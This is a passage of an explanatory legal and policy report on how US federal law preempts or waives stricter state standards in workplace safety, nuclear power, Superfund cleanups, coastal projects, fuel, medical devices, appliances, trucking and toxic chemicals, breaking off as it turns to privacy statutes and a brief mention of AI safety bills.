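The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 sets a floor only for states with federally approved plans. Any state may regulate a workplace issue that no federal standard covers. If a federal standard exists, a state that wants its own rules on that issue must submit a plan to the Secretary of Labor, who approves it if the state's standards and enforcement are "at least as effective" as the federal program. The state needs inspectors, legal powers and money, although the federal government may pay up to half the cost. By 2025, 21 states and Puerto Rico ran approved plans that covered private employers. In the other states, federal standards apply and the state cannot add to them.

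Illinois had no such plan for private employers when it passed two licensing laws in 1988 for people who work with hazardous waste. Federal rules already required 40 hours of training and three days of supervised field experience. Illinois added a written exam and, for crane operators, 4,000 hours of experience. It argued that the laws protected the public as well as the workers.

The Supreme Court struck down most of these requirements, 5 to 4, in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992). Although employers could have obeyed both sets of rules, four justices thought unapproved state rules would frustrate Congress's plan to have one regulator for each workplace issue. Justice Kennedy found that the statute expressly preempted such rules. A state law that directly regulates workers' safety needs federal approval even if it also protects the public, but this does not apply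 to general laws, such as traffic and fire rules, that treat workers like everyone else. The four dissenters read the statute as an ordinary floor, under which a state needed an approved plan to replace the federal standards but not to supplement them.

An unapproved state workplace rule is thus void, as an unwaived California car standard is. But a state seeking workplace authority must take over enforcement as well as defend its standards, whereas California has to defend only its standards. The state may then be stricter without showing a special local need, except in standards for products that move in interstate commerce. Those must respond to "compelling local conditions" and must not unduly burden that commerce.

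### Nuclear safety: a federal ceiling

Around 1970 Minnesota issued a permit for the Monticello nuclear plant that allowed much smaller radioactive releases than the Atomic Energy Commission did. The plant's owner sued, and in *Northern States Power v. Minnesota* (1971) a federal appeals court struck down the state's limits because Congress had given the commission sole authority over radiation hazards from reactors. The Supreme Court affirmed the next year without an opinion. This was field preemption, so the limits were void whether or not the plant could have met them.

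California avoided the same result by restricting nuclear plants on economic grounds. In 1976 it stopped approving new ones until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their high-level waste permanently. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court confirmed that states could not regulate nuclear safety but let the moratorium stand. It accepted California's explanation that plants with nowhere to send their waste might become unpredictably expensive, and states had traditionally regulated the economics of electricity. A state may therefore refuse new nuclear plants for economic reasons, even though it may not require plants to operate more safely.

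Congress had by then made an exception for air pollution by extending the Clean Air Act to radioactive pollutants in its 1977 amendments, which let states set stricter limits on a nuclear plant's stack emissions. Federal standards remained a ceiling for the rest of reactor safety.

### States that forbid themselves to go further

Many states do not use the freedom that a federal floor gives them, and some have prohibited their own agencies from using it. In Kentucky, for example, an agency's regulations to carry out federal law can be no more stringent than that law. Other states allow stricter rules only after the agency produces extra evidence or a formal justification. In *State Constraints* (2013), a survey of water law, the Environmental Law Institute counted 36 states whose laws could restrict state or local regulation beyond the Clean Water Act. That total includes laws that protect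 property owners as well as direct limits on stringency, so it overstates the number of outright bans.

Under an outright ban, the federal floor is also a ceiling for the state's agencies, although the legislature can still pass a stricter law or repeal the ban. This limit on agencies became important for wetlands in 2023, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Sackett v. EPA* reduced federal power over millions of acres. The Clean Water Act left every state free to protect those wetlands, but in a state with such a ban, the agency might have to wait for the legislature to act.

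## 1972–2005: State standards that bind until a federal agency waives them

A few federal statutes let an agency or the President waive a state standard for a particular site, project or emergency. The most complete example is the Superfund cleanup program, which Congress created in 1980 through the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA).

In the late 1970s, Congress and the EPA thought they could clean up a site by "scraping a few inches of soil off the ground", and they badly underestimated the number of sites. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Akzo Coatings of America Inc* (1991) recounts that critics soon accused the EPA of working slowly and making "sweetheart" deals that saved companies money at the public's expense. In 1986 Congress added section 121, which requires cleanups to meet stricter state standards unless the EPA has one of six reasons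 to waive them.

### Which state standards count

Section 121(d), set out in the U.S. Code's *Cleanup standards*, covers a state standard only if it is stricter than the federal one, the state has promulgated it, and the state identifies it to the EPA in time. It must also be "applicable" or "relevant and appropriate" to the pollution at the site. Lawyers call qualifying federal and state standards ARARs, short for "applicable or relevant and appropriate requirements". A cleanup that leaves hazardous substances on the site must meet every ARAR by the time the work ends.

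A state standard counts as promulgated if it is legally enforceable and applies generally, according to the EPA's *ARARs Q's & A's* (1990). A health department's advice on safe arsenic levels would not qualify. A rule that covered only Superfund sites would not qualify either, so a state cannot write especially strict rules just for cleanups under the federal program.

A standard is "applicable" if the site meets all the conditions in the law that created the standard. Federal drinking-water limits, for example, cover only public water systems above a certain size. If no such system draws on the polluted groundwater beneath an old dump, the limits are not applicable there, but they may still be "relevant and appropriate" because people might one day drink the water.

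In *Documenting Applicable, or Relevant and Appropriate Requirements*, a memo to the EPA's regional offices, Douchand (2023) explains that officials have little discretion over whether a standard is applicable, but use professional judgment to decide whether it is relevant and appropriate. They compare the standard with the site on up to eight factors, including purpose, the substances involved and the possible uses of the water or land. They may also adopt only part of a requirement. Whatever they adopt binds the cleanup as fully as an applicable standard would, according to the EPA's *CERCLA Compliance with Other Laws Manual* (1988).

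This judgment gives the EPA a good deal of power over state standards before it considers a waiver. If officials decide that a state rule does not suit the site, they can leave it out without meeting any of the six grounds for a waiver.

The state has to identify its standards at the right time. *Best Practice Process for Identifying and Determining State ARARs Status* (Woolford, 2017) describes the timetable for sites where the EPA is in charge. While the EPA is studying the site, it asks the state in writing for standards that apply to the chemicals found there and to the type of location, such as a wetland or floodplain. The state has 30 working days to answer. Once the EPA has narrowed down the possible cleanup methods, it asks for state rules on those methods, such as limits on pumping treated water back into the ground, and the state has another 30 working days to answer.

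If the EPA rejects or intends to waive a standard that the state has named, it must formally notify the state when it sends its study of the cleanup options. Staff on both sides try to settle the disagreement and refer it to their superiors if they fail. The state cannot force the EPA to apply its standard by withholding a permit, because CERCLA exempts work done entirely on the site from federal, state and local permits.

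### Six grounds for a waiver

Five of the six grounds cover federal standards as well as state ones:

- The work is only part of a larger cleanup that will meet the standard in the end. A system that pumps out polluted groundwater, treats it and returns it to the ground may make the groundwater worse for a while. The EPA allows a waiver for that period if the water will be fit for its current use when the work ends.
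- Meeting the standard would create more risk to health or the environment than the alternatives. For example, heavy pumping can draw pollution from shallow groundwater into deeper rock. Deeb and Hawley (2014), in *Remediation of Contaminated Groundwater at Complex Sites*, report that the EPA used this ground for the groundwater at a DuPont pigment plant in Newport, Delaware.
- Meeting the standard is "technically impracticable from an engineering perspective". At Pinette's Salvage Yard in Maine, about 1,000 gallons of fluid containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, leaked from old electrical transformers. The PCBs stuck to soil particles underground and kept dissolving into the water, so the EPA waived Maine's limit of 0.5 parts per billion.
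- Another method will perform as well as the one the standard requires. Suppose a state requires a thick clay cover over buried waste, and a thinner synthetic cover would keep out just as much rain.
- Superfund itself is paying, and meeting the standard would leave too little money for other sites. Suppose the last traces of a chemical at a remote mine would cost $50 million to remove, and the same money could protect the drinking water of several towns.

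A company paying for a cleanup cannot use the last of these grounds, and no other ground lets the EPA waive a standard merely because meeting it is expensive.

The sixth ground covers only state standards and depends on the state's own record. The EPA may waive a standard if the state "has not consistently applied" it in similar circumstances at other cleanups in the state and has not shown that it intends to. Suppose a state's rules require polluters to restore groundwater to its natural condition, but the state has let the owners of a dozen old landfills stop at the federal drinking-water limit. If the state then insists on full restoration at a Superfund site, the EPA can waive the rule and require cleanup only to the federal limit.

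The EPA only has to compare what the state demands at this site with what it has demanded elsewhere. It does not have to find the standard unreasonable, too costly, or stricter than the pollution calls for. Without such a test, a state would have good reason to save its strictest demands for sites where the federal government or an out-of-state company was paying. A state with a new standard has no record of applying it, but it can keep the standard by showing that it intends to apply it to everyone.

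Congress wrote a separate rule for state standards that would in effect ban the burial of hazardous waste statewide. Such a standard normally does not apply if the EPA has chosen burial in that state as part of a cleanup. The state can enforce the standard only if it adopted it formally and for general use, based it on geology or similar considerations, arranges another place for the waste, and pays the extra cost.

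### How often the EPA waives a standard

The EPA's guidance page, *Applicable or Relevant and Appropriate Requirements (ARARs)*, lists a count for only one kind of waiver, technical impracticability. That count, *Summary of Technical Impracticability Waivers at National Priorities List Sites* (2012), reports 91 waivers at 85 sites between 1988 and 2011. The EPA issued no more than 11 in any year, and none in 2008 or 2010. More than 1,600 sites had been on the national list by then, so about one in twenty had received such a waiver.

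Most of these waivers set aside federal rather than state limits. Fifty-five waived a federal drinking-water limit for at least one pollutant, and 27 waived a state drinking-water standard. The reasons were usually physical, and complex geology, such as fractured rock, contributed to 54 of the waivers. In more than 90% of the cases where the EPA had an estimate of the time needed to meet the standard, that estimate was over 100 years.

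Deeb and Hawley rank technical impracticability as the second most common kind of waiver, apparently behind the temporary waivers for unfinished cleanups. States are therefore unlikely to have lost many standards to waivers for inconsistency, although the EPA's guidance gives no figure for those. The count of waivers also excludes state standards that officials had already ruled out as not relevant or appropriate.

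### Paying to keep the standard

Section 121(f) gives a state unusual rights when the EPA proposes a waiver. At least 30 days before a settlement in which companies agree to do the cleanup takes effect as a court order, the EPA must ask the state whether it accepts the waiver. A state that objects has a right to join the court case. If it shows from the EPA's records that the finding behind the waiver lacks "substantial evidence", the companies must meet the state's standard.

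A state that loses can still have its standard if it pays the additional cost. For example, suppose reducing a pollutant to the federal limit of 10 units would cost $20 million, and reaching the state's limit of 5 would cost $26 million. If the EPA has validly waived the state's limit, the companies owe only the $20 million, but the state can pay the other $6 million to have the site cleaned up to 5.

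Similar terms apply at federal facilities, with tighter deadlines. The state has 30 days to sue after it learns of the decision. If it loses and still wants its standard met, it has 60 days to pay the extra cost. Section 121(f) gives the state neither option when the EPA does the work itself with Superfund money, but the state can comment on a proposed waiver, and the EPA must explain its decision.

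Under an ordinary federal floor, the polluter pays the whole cost of meeting a stricter state standard. After a Superfund waiver, the state's taxpayers pay the extra cost of meeting it, so the state has to decide whether the cleaner site is worth the money. This protects companies from demands that a state would be unwilling to fund, but a poor state may give up a standard that a richer one would keep.

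### *Akzo*: a binding rule without a number

In the late 1960s, industrial waste was dumped illegally on about 110 acres in Rose Township, Michigan. In 1987 the EPA planned, with Michigan's agreement, to dig up and burn about 50,000 cubic yards of soil. The EPA then settled with twelve companies, including Ford and General Motors, on a plan to burn only half of the soil. The companies would flush the rest with water and treat what came out, which would save them roughly $12 million. The original study had rejected flushing because water would not pass evenly through the site's layers of sand and clay.

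Michigan went to court. Its law prohibited discharging any substance that "is or may become injurious" to health or various uses of water, and its regulations prohibited degrading usable groundwater below its natural local quality. The companies argued that rules without a numerical limit were too vague to enforce.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, disagreed, reasoning that CERCLA does not require a numerical standard and that a study of the local groundwater could show its natural quality. The court also found Michigan's rules stricter than the federal ones. Some wells at the site contained 140 parts per billion of vinyl chloride. The federal limit was 2 parts per billion, but because vinyl chloride is synthetic, its natural level would be at or near zero.

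Michigan lost the case anyway. The court held that the EPA had implicitly waived the state's rules for the flushing because it was only part of a larger cleanup. If flushing failed, the companies would have to find another permanent method that met every standard. The EPA had not published its reasons for the waiver, as CERCLA requires, but the court let the settlement stand. It added that judges without scientific training would find it hard to overrule the EPA on whether such a plan would work.

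A general state rule can bind a federal cleanup, but the EPA has much influence over what the rule requires. In its 1990 guidance, the agency claims "considerable discretion" over a general state goal that has no detailed regulations behind it, and warns that a vague goal may not count at all. A state standard is more likely to hold if it sets a numerical limit. The court also weakened the protection states get from published reasons for a waiver, because it was willing to infer one. Douchand, however, tells EPA offices that they must describe and justify any waiver in the formal decision on a site.

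### *United States v. Colorado*: a second route for the state

The Army's Rocky Mountain Arsenal near Denver was one of the most polluted places in the country. Its 93-acre pond, Basin F, had received millions of gallons of liquid hazardous waste. In 1984 the EPA authorized Colorado to run its own hazardous-waste program in place of the federal one. Colorado rejected the Army's plan for closing the basin, wrote its own and sued to enforce it. The Army argued that it was already cleaning up the basin under CERCLA and that this barred the state from enforcing its plan.

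A federal district court sided with Colorado in February 1989. The next month, the EPA added Basin F to the national list of priority sites, and the same court later ruled that the state could no longer enforce its order. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. State of Colorado* (1993) reversed that ruling. CERCLA's savings clauses preserve a state's power to impose additional requirements and leave polluters' duties under other laws unchanged. Congress wrote these clauses in 1980, six years before it created the process for bringing state standards into cleanups. The court concluded that this process could not be a state's only way to influence a cleanup.

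The government relied on *Akzo*, but the Tenth Circuit thought that case was different because Michigan had been challenging the EPA's choice of cleanup method, while Colorado was enforcing a separate hazardous-waste law under authority that the EPA had given it. Under section 121, a state can insist only that the finished cleanup meets its standards, but Colorado could use its own hazardous-waste program to require the Army to get its plans approved before carrying them out.

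The decision does not settle whether a state can use its own program to enforce a standard that the EPA has validly waived, because the court did not have to decide that question. If a state can, a Superfund waiver would give much less relief at sites where the state has this second source of authority.

The district court had seen another reason to keep Colorado involved. The Army wanted to spend as little as possible on the basin, and the EPA was supposed to supervise it, yet the same Justice Department lawyers represented both.

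### Military bases and other federal facilities

Federal facilities must obey state hazardous-waste law like anyone else, but the President may exempt one if doing so is in "the paramount interest of the United States". The Army could have asked the President to exempt the arsenal. Colorado was free to act partly because nothing in the court's record showed such an exemption.

An exemption from hazardous-waste law lasts up to a year, and the President can renew it. A lack of money does not justify one unless the President has asked Congress for the funds and Congress has refused. The clean air and clean water laws contain similar powers. CERCLA has a separate exemption for military and nuclear-weapons sites, which requires a threat to national security.

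Presidents have seldom used these powers. In 1980 President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a base in Puerto Rico where the government planned to house Cuban and Haitian refugees, from several environmental laws. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the Air Force's secret site near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51, after former workers sued over the burning of hazardous waste there. That exemption covered only rules that would force the Air Force to disclose classified information. It was limited to one year, but later presidents kept renewing it.

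Even without an exemption, a federal facility could once break a binding state hazardous-waste rule and not be fined. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations of hazardous-waste law, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity. Congress gave it up later that year.

### Coastal projects

The Coastal Zone Management Act of 1972 gives states influence over projects that need a federal license, such as pipelines and offshore drilling. Once a state has written a coastal program and the Commerce Department has approved it, anyone who wants a federal license for a project affecting the state's coast must certify that the project complies with the program's enforceable policies. If the state objects within six months, the federal agency cannot issue the license.

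The applicant can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who may override the objection if the project is necessary for national security or consistent with the act's objectives. Under the department's regulations, a project is consistent with those objectives only if it significantly furthers a national interest covered by the act, that interest outweighs the harm to the coast, and no reasonable alternative would satisfy the state's policies.

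States have done fairly well under this test. By about 2010, the department had decided a little over 40 appeals on their merits and had sided with the state in roughly two-thirds of them. Many other appeals were settled or withdrawn, so these decisions reflect only part of the bargaining that the override power makes possible.

The availability of a reasonable alternative can decide a case. In 2008 California objected to a toll road that would have run through a state park at San Onofre. The Commerce Department upheld the objection because it found at least one reasonable alternative and no national security need for the road. The Secretary has to decide only whether the project justifies an exception to the state's policy, not whether the policy is a good one.

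Even a successful appeal may not save a project. In 2004 the Commerce Department overrode Connecticut's objection to the Islander East gas pipeline under Long Island Sound. But Connecticut also refused to certify the pipeline under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, and the Commerce Secretary had no power to override that refusal. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2008, and the pipeline was never built.

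The President can exempt a federal agency's own project from the coastal act, but only after a court has found a violation. President George W. Bush did this in January 2008 for Navy sonar training off Southern California, after environmental groups had won a court order to protect whales.

### Fuel in an emergency

State gasoline and diesel standards can need federal approval to take effect and to stay in force. The Clean Air Act generally preempts state limits on fuel ingredients that the EPA has regulated, except in California. Another state can set its own limit if the EPA approves it as necessary to meet a national air quality standard. Texas, for example, requires cleaner-burning diesel in the eastern half of the state under a federally approved plan.

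A special blend can cause trouble when a hurricane shuts refineries, because suppliers cannot simply bring in ordinary fuel from elsewhere. The Energy Policy Act, signed in August 2005, lets the EPA temporarily waive federal fuel standards and the state standards it has approved. The Secretary of Energy must agree, and the EPA must find that:

- extreme and unusual circumstances are preventing an adequate supply;
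- the cause is a natural disaster, an equipment failure or some other event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented, and not poor planning by suppliers;
- a waiver is in the public interest.

The waiver must cover the smallest area and shortest time needed to solve the problem, and can last no more than 20 days unless the EPA renews it. Hurricane Katrina struck three weeks after the act became law, and the EPA began issuing waivers almost at once. It issued more after later hurricanes and in 2021, when a cyberattack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast.

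A company that wants a Superfund waiver has to wait for a long study of the site, but a fuel waiver can take effect within a day or so. The EPA can act that fast because a fuel waiver lasts only a short time and doesn't change the underlying standard. When the waiver expires, the state's rule applies again without a new decision by the state.

Repeated renewals can weaken that limit. In 2022 the EPA cited the war in Ukraine when it waived the federal summertime cap on fuel vapor for gasoline containing 15% ethanol. It renewed the waiver throughout the summer and issued new ones in each of the next three summers. By the fourth summer, it was hard to call the need for a waiver unforeseeable. These waivers mainly relaxed a federal standard, but the EPA has the same power over the state fuel standards it has approved.

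## 1976–2016: Agencies judge stricter state rules case by case

A fuel waiver lasts a few weeks and a Superfund waiver covers one site, but a company that sells the same product in every state needs to know whether a state's rule will bind it permanently. Starting in the mid-1970s, Congress passed several statutes that void stricter state rules but let a federal agency make exceptions. These exceptions resemble the waiver for California's car rules, except that any state may apply and the state usually bears the burden of proof. In truck safety, however, a stricter state rule stands until the agency rules against it.

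### Medical devices: the hearing-aid exemptions

Congress brought medical devices under federal safety regulation in 1976, partly because of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that two million American women had used before its dangers became known. Section 521, titled *State and local requirements respecting devices* in the U.S. Code, forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may exempt a state requirement if it is more stringent than the federal one, or if "compelling local conditions" require it and the device would still comply with federal law. The statute sets no deadline for the FDA's decision.

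The FDA's *Exemptions from Federal Preemption of State and Local Medical Device Requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, counts a state rule as more stringent if it is more restrictive or is expected to protect people better. A more stringent rule can qualify for an exemption, but the FDA cannot grant one that would be against the best interest of public health, and it also considers the burden on interstate commerce.

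Massachusetts challenged that condition. Federal rules from 1977 required a medical evaluation before anyone bought a hearing aid, but an adult could decline it after a warning. In 1978 Massachusetts let adults decline only on religious grounds and required a hearing test by a physician or audiologist. In October 1980 the FDA let Massachusetts require the hearing test only for children under 18, because it thought they would benefit from an audiologist's help with language and schooling. For adults, it concluded that the test could make hearing aids more expensive without ensuring that they helped.

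Massachusetts argued that Congress had made strictness the test and that the FDA had substituted its own views. In *Com. of Mass. v. Hayes* (1982), Judge Coffin, writing for the federal appeals court in Boston, rejected this argument because the statute provides that the agency "may" grant an exemption. The House had refused to put that word into California's car waiver. The state therefore had to show that its rule would benefit public health, and the FDA did not have to show that it would do harm. Massachusetts said hearing-aid dealers were abusing adults' right to decline an evaluation but offered no documentation. None of the other 38 states that answered an FDA survey reported major problems.

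Massachusetts also objected that the FDA was simply asking whether it would adopt the same rule nationwide. The court accepted this approach where the agency had already considered and rejected the rule and the state had no new evidence. The ruling makes the exemption much less useful, because a state is most likely to want a stricter rule where it thinks the federal agency was wrong.

The FDA approved many state rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Listing of Specific State and Local Exemptions* once contained decisions, mostly from 1980, for 21 states and the District of Columbia. Sixteen of these 22 jurisdictions obtained at least one exemption. Hawaii, for example, could require a medical examination for children aged ten or under but could not stop adults from declining one for personal reasons.

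In 2017 Congress told the FDA to let adults with mild or moderate hearing loss buy hearing aids over the counter, and barred states from restricting those sales. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2022) carried this out. It also repealed the old federal conditions of sale and removed the related exemption decisions. The agency noted that only about a fifth of the people who could benefit from a hearing aid sought help, and gave high cost as one likely reason. It had also objected to the Massachusetts hearing test over cost.

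States may have gained some freedom over prescription hearing aids, because the FDA interprets section 521 as voiding a state requirement only where a specific federal requirement exists. By June 2026, the list of exemption decisions contained only two refusals, both for California.

### Appliances: "unusual and compelling" interests

Once a federal efficiency standard covers a household appliance, federal law voids state standards for its energy or water use. At first, the Department of Energy could make an exception for a stricter state standard that served a significant state or local interest and did not unduly burden interstate commerce. Congress tightened the conditions in 1987. The Senate committee wrote in its report that "achieving the waiver is difficult", a line quoted in the Department of Energy's *Energy Efficiency Program for Consumer Products* (2006).

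Under the U.S. Code's *Effect on other law*, a state must now prove that it needs its standard to meet "unusual and compelling" energy or water interests that differ substantially from the rest of the country's. The standard must also be preferable to the alternatives, including waiting for manufacturers to improve their products on their own. A very dry state could therefore be denied a waiver if rebates on efficient washing machines would save as much water at less cost.

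Even if the state proves all this, the department must refuse if opponents prove that the standard would significantly burden manufacturers or sellers nationwide, or would probably take a type of product off the state's market. The department has six months to decide, or a year if it explains the delay. If it grants a waiver, the state standard cannot apply to products made in the next three years, or five if retooling would be a heavy burden.

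California was the first state to petition under the 1987 test. Its legislature had ordered water standards for home washing machines in 2002, believing that they accounted for 22% of a typical household's water use. The state set a maximum "water factor" (gallons used per load divided by tub size in cubic feet) of 8.5 from 2007 and 6.0 from 2010. It expected the standards to save as much water each year as San Diego used.

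The federal government had an energy standard for these machines but no water standard, because the department thought it had no authority to set one. The energy standard alone voided California's water standard, so no water limit applied.

The Department of Energy accepted California's petition as complete in December 2005 and denied it a year later. When California asked it to reconsider, the department did nothing for 30 days, which counted as a second denial under its rules. In *California Energy Commission v. DOE* (2009), Judge Canby, writing for the federal appeals court in San Francisco, found all three of the department's reasons arbitrary.

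One of the department's reasons was that California's 2007 start date left less than the required three years. The court pointed out that a state cannot know when the department will rule, and that California's own regulations delayed the standards until a waiver took effect. The department accepted that California's water needs were unusually large, but also said it lacked the data to compare the standard with the alternatives. Those data were in the state's rulemaking record, and the department itself had told the public where to find that record.

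The department's remaining reason was that the 2010 limit would eliminate top-loading machines. None of them met it in 2006, and the best had a water factor of 6.3. The court said the department should have asked whether manufacturers could improve on that by 5% in time, and should have answered testimony from the utility Pacific Gas & Electric that they could.

California had asked for an order granting the waiver, but the court only sent the petition back. *A red-letter day for washing machines*, a 2009 post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, predicted that the standards would take effect several years late. Because of the three-year rule, even a waiver granted on the day of the ruling could not have applied to machines made before late 2012. By then, Congress had set a federal water limit of 9.5 from 2011, which was weaker than California's limit for 2007.

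The Department of Energy's *State Petitions for Exemption from Federal Preemption* lists only one other petition, which Massachusetts filed for gas furnaces. States have little reason to apply when they must prove so much and then wait at least three years.

In 2007, Congress took a different approach for one product, metal halide lamp fixtures. If the department finished its standards for them more than 180 days late, federal law would no longer void California's standards for the fixtures, and California would not need a waiver.

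### Hazardous cargo

The Hazardous Materials Transportation Act of 1975 voided state and local rules that were inconsistent with the federal ones. The Department of Transportation could let such a rule stand if it provided greater safety without unduly burdening interstate commerce. The Environmental Law Reporter (1982) argued that this arrangement tended to turn state and federal regulators into adversaries, citing New York City as an example.

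In 1976 New York City effectively banned trucks from carrying spent nuclear fuel through its streets. The U.S. Department of Transportation accepted the ban in 1978 because no federal routing rule existed yet. In 1981 the department adopted a rule that sent such trucks along interstate highways and overrode local bans. A district court sided with the city in 1982, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1983. The city then applied for a waiver, which the department refused in 1985.

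The country's most densely populated big city had a stronger claim to special local danger than almost any other applicant could have had. But a ban also sends the trucks onto other communities' roads, and a federal agency that has to consider the whole route will tend to give the local danger less weight than the city does.

Congress amended the act in 1990 and made it harder for states to set different rules. On five subjects, including packaging and labeling, a state rule is now void unless it is substantively the same as the federal one. A state can still ask for a waiver, but its rule must protect the public at least as well as the federal rules and must not unreasonably burden commerce. The statute sets no deadline for deciding on the request.

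### Truck safety: California's meal and rest breaks

The U.S. Code's *Review and preemption of State laws and regulations*, which dates from 1984, requires the Secretary of Transportation to compare state safety laws for commercial vehicles, such as trucks and buses, with the federal rules. States may not enforce a less stringent law, but they may enforce a stricter or additional one unless the Secretary finds that it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule or would unreasonably burden interstate commerce.

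Any one of these findings is enough for the Secretary to block a state rule. The Secretary may also count the combined burden of similar laws in other states, and so can block a modest rule because too many other states have one like it.

California requires employers to give workers a 30-minute meal break within the first five hours of a shift, and a 10-minute rest for every four hours. Federal rules require only one 30-minute break for most truck drivers, after eight hours. In 2008 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which acts for the Secretary of Transportation, declined to review California's rules. It reasoned that the rules applied to workers in general and so were not laws on vehicle safety.

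In December 2018, at the request of trucking associations, the same agency reversed its position and made all three findings against the California rules. It thought the extra stops added no safety beyond what the federal rules already provided and would worsen a shortage of truck parking. It also took into account the burden of break rules in about 20 states. In 2020 it made similar decisions about break rules for California's bus drivers and Washington State's truck drivers. A federal appeals court upheld the 2018 decision in 2021, deferring to the agency's reading of the statute under a doctrine that the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

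The Secretary can open a review at any time, so a stricter state rule is never permanently safe. California's break rules survived one challenge but not another ten years later, under the same statute.

Anyone, including the losing state, can ask for a waiver of the decision. The applicant must show that the waiver is consistent with the public interest and with safe driving. The Secretary must then grant it "as expeditiously as possible", but the statute sets no deadline. In August 2023 the agency invited petitions and asked applicants to address truck parking and supply chains. California and the Teamsters union were among the applicants.

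### Toxic chemicals: the pause

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 lets the EPA regulate chemicals and the products that contain them. The act's original preemption provision, section 18, generally left states free to restrict a chemical until the EPA restricted it. After that, a state that wanted a different rule could apply for an exemption. It had to show that its rule would provide a significantly higher degree of protection and would not unduly burden interstate commerce. States seldom needed an exemption, because the EPA restricted only a handful of existing chemicals in forty years.

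Manufacturers took part in reforming the act largely because they wanted federal law to displace a patchwork of state rules, according to Inside EPA's *Attorneys Seek Preemption As States Remain Active On Chemicals* (2025). The Lautenberg Act, signed on June 22, 2016, rewrote section 18 and required the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals.

Suppose a state wants to ban a solvent in paint strippers. It may do so until the EPA names the solvent a high priority and publishes the scope of its evaluation. After that, the state cannot adopt a new ban until the EPA publishes the evaluation or misses its deadline for doing so, whichever comes first. This restriction is known as the pause. The EPA has three years to finish and can extend the deadline by six months.

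If the EPA finds that the solvent poses no unreasonable risk, state restrictions on it become void. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, the state can act again until the EPA's own restrictions take effect and override the state's ban. The EPA is supposed to issue those restrictions within two years. A state therefore has more freedom to regulate a chemical that the EPA has just found dangerous than one it is still studying.

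Federal law displaces state restrictions only for the hazards and uses that the EPA considered. If the EPA considered a solvent's use in paint strippers but not in toys, a state could still ban it in toys. States may also require companies to report information that no federal rule requires, and they keep most of their powers over air, water and waste.

Congress also protected older state laws. A state can keep enforcing restrictions it imposed before April 22, 2016. It can also take any action under a law that was in effect on August 31, 2003, and EPA, in its *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act*, interprets this to include regulations the state has not yet written. California and Massachusetts, which have broad chemical laws from the 1980s, benefit most from the 2003 date. A state that passed the same kind of law in 2004 would have to rely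 on the other exceptions or ask for a waiver.

### Two chemical waivers and what happens if the EPA is late

During the pause, the EPA must grant a waiver if the state's rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce or cause a violation of federal law, and if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science. A state that does not meet these conditions still qualifies if it enacted its law or proposed its regulation within 18 months after the EPA began deciding whether the chemical was a priority, and before the EPA published the scope of its evaluation. The waiver lasts until the EPA publishes the evaluation.

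After the EPA makes its final decision on a chemical, a waiver is harder to get, and the EPA may refuse one even if the state qualifies. The state must show that "compelling conditions" justify its rule, that the rule would not unduly burden commerce or cause a violation of federal law, and that it addresses a risk identified through the best available science. The medical-device law refers to "compelling local conditions", but this statute omits the word "local". A state could therefore argue that a danger is compelling even if it is the same everywhere, though no court has settled the point.

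Unlike the 1976 version, neither test directly requires the state's rule to be more protective than the federal one. A state that wants to ban something the EPA has only limited could probably show easily that its rule is more protective. It would have more trouble with the burden on commerce, because a manufacturer may have to reformulate a product for the whole country to keep selling it in one large state.

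A late evaluation ends the pause, and states remain free to act while the EPA's own restrictions are overdue. If the EPA is late in answering a request for a waiver, the result depends on the kind of waiver:

- If it does not answer a request for a waiver from the pause within 110 days, the request succeeds automatically ten days later. For an application filed on March 1, the deadline is June 19 and the waiver takes effect on June 29. Nobody can challenge an automatic waiver in court.
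- If it does not answer a request for a waiver from a final decision within 180 days, nothing happens automatically. The state's rule stays void, and the state's main remedy is to sue for an answer.

Congress thus made delay work against manufacturers during the evaluation and against states afterwards. The Administrator must also decide each application personally, so staff cannot quietly refuse one.

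### Why states have hardly needed the chemical waivers

No state appears to have applied for either kind of waiver. The pause did not cover the first ten chemicals the EPA evaluated, and it does not cover evaluations that manufacturers request. For many later chemicals, the EPA has missed its deadline. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported in June that a court order required the EPA to finish ten more evaluations by the end of 2026. For seven of these chemicals, the EPA had published the scope in August 2020 but still had no draft evaluation. The pause on those seven had ended by early 2024.

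Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA’s Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* reported in May 2026 that a missed deadline had let states regulate more than a dozen chemicals, but few had developed any rules. Evaluating a chemical takes toxicologists and money. A state may also hesitate to write a rule that a federal rule could displace within a few years.

Industry groups raised a different complaint in a petition, arguing that a 2024 EPA rule nullifies the preemption provisions. Under the rule, the EPA examines all of a chemical's uses and then makes a single finding for the whole chemical. If a solvent is dangerous in paint stripper but harmless inside sealed factory equipment, the EPA finds that the solvent as a whole poses an unreasonable risk, so the harmless use never gets the finding of safety that would void state restrictions on it. In September 2025 the EPA proposed returning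 to a separate finding for each use, which would displace more state restrictions without any change to section 18.

Congress was also considering changes to the act. The EPA's authority to collect fees from chemical companies was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Beveridge & Diamond reported that by June, committees in both chambers had drafted bills to renew it and make other significant changes to the act, but no one had introduced either draft. The firm expected any broader bill to deal with the backlog of new chemicals, risk evaluation and risk management. Industry lawyers had also urged Congress to clarify section 18. Even a bill that left section 18 alone could alter the states' powers, because the scope and timing of the EPA's evaluations determine which state rules federal law displaces.

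### Who decides that a state law is more protective

Congress can also preserve more protective state laws without requiring a waiver. Someone must then decide which laws qualify, an issue that also arises with AI safety bills. Two privacy statutes from the late 1990s handle that decision differently.

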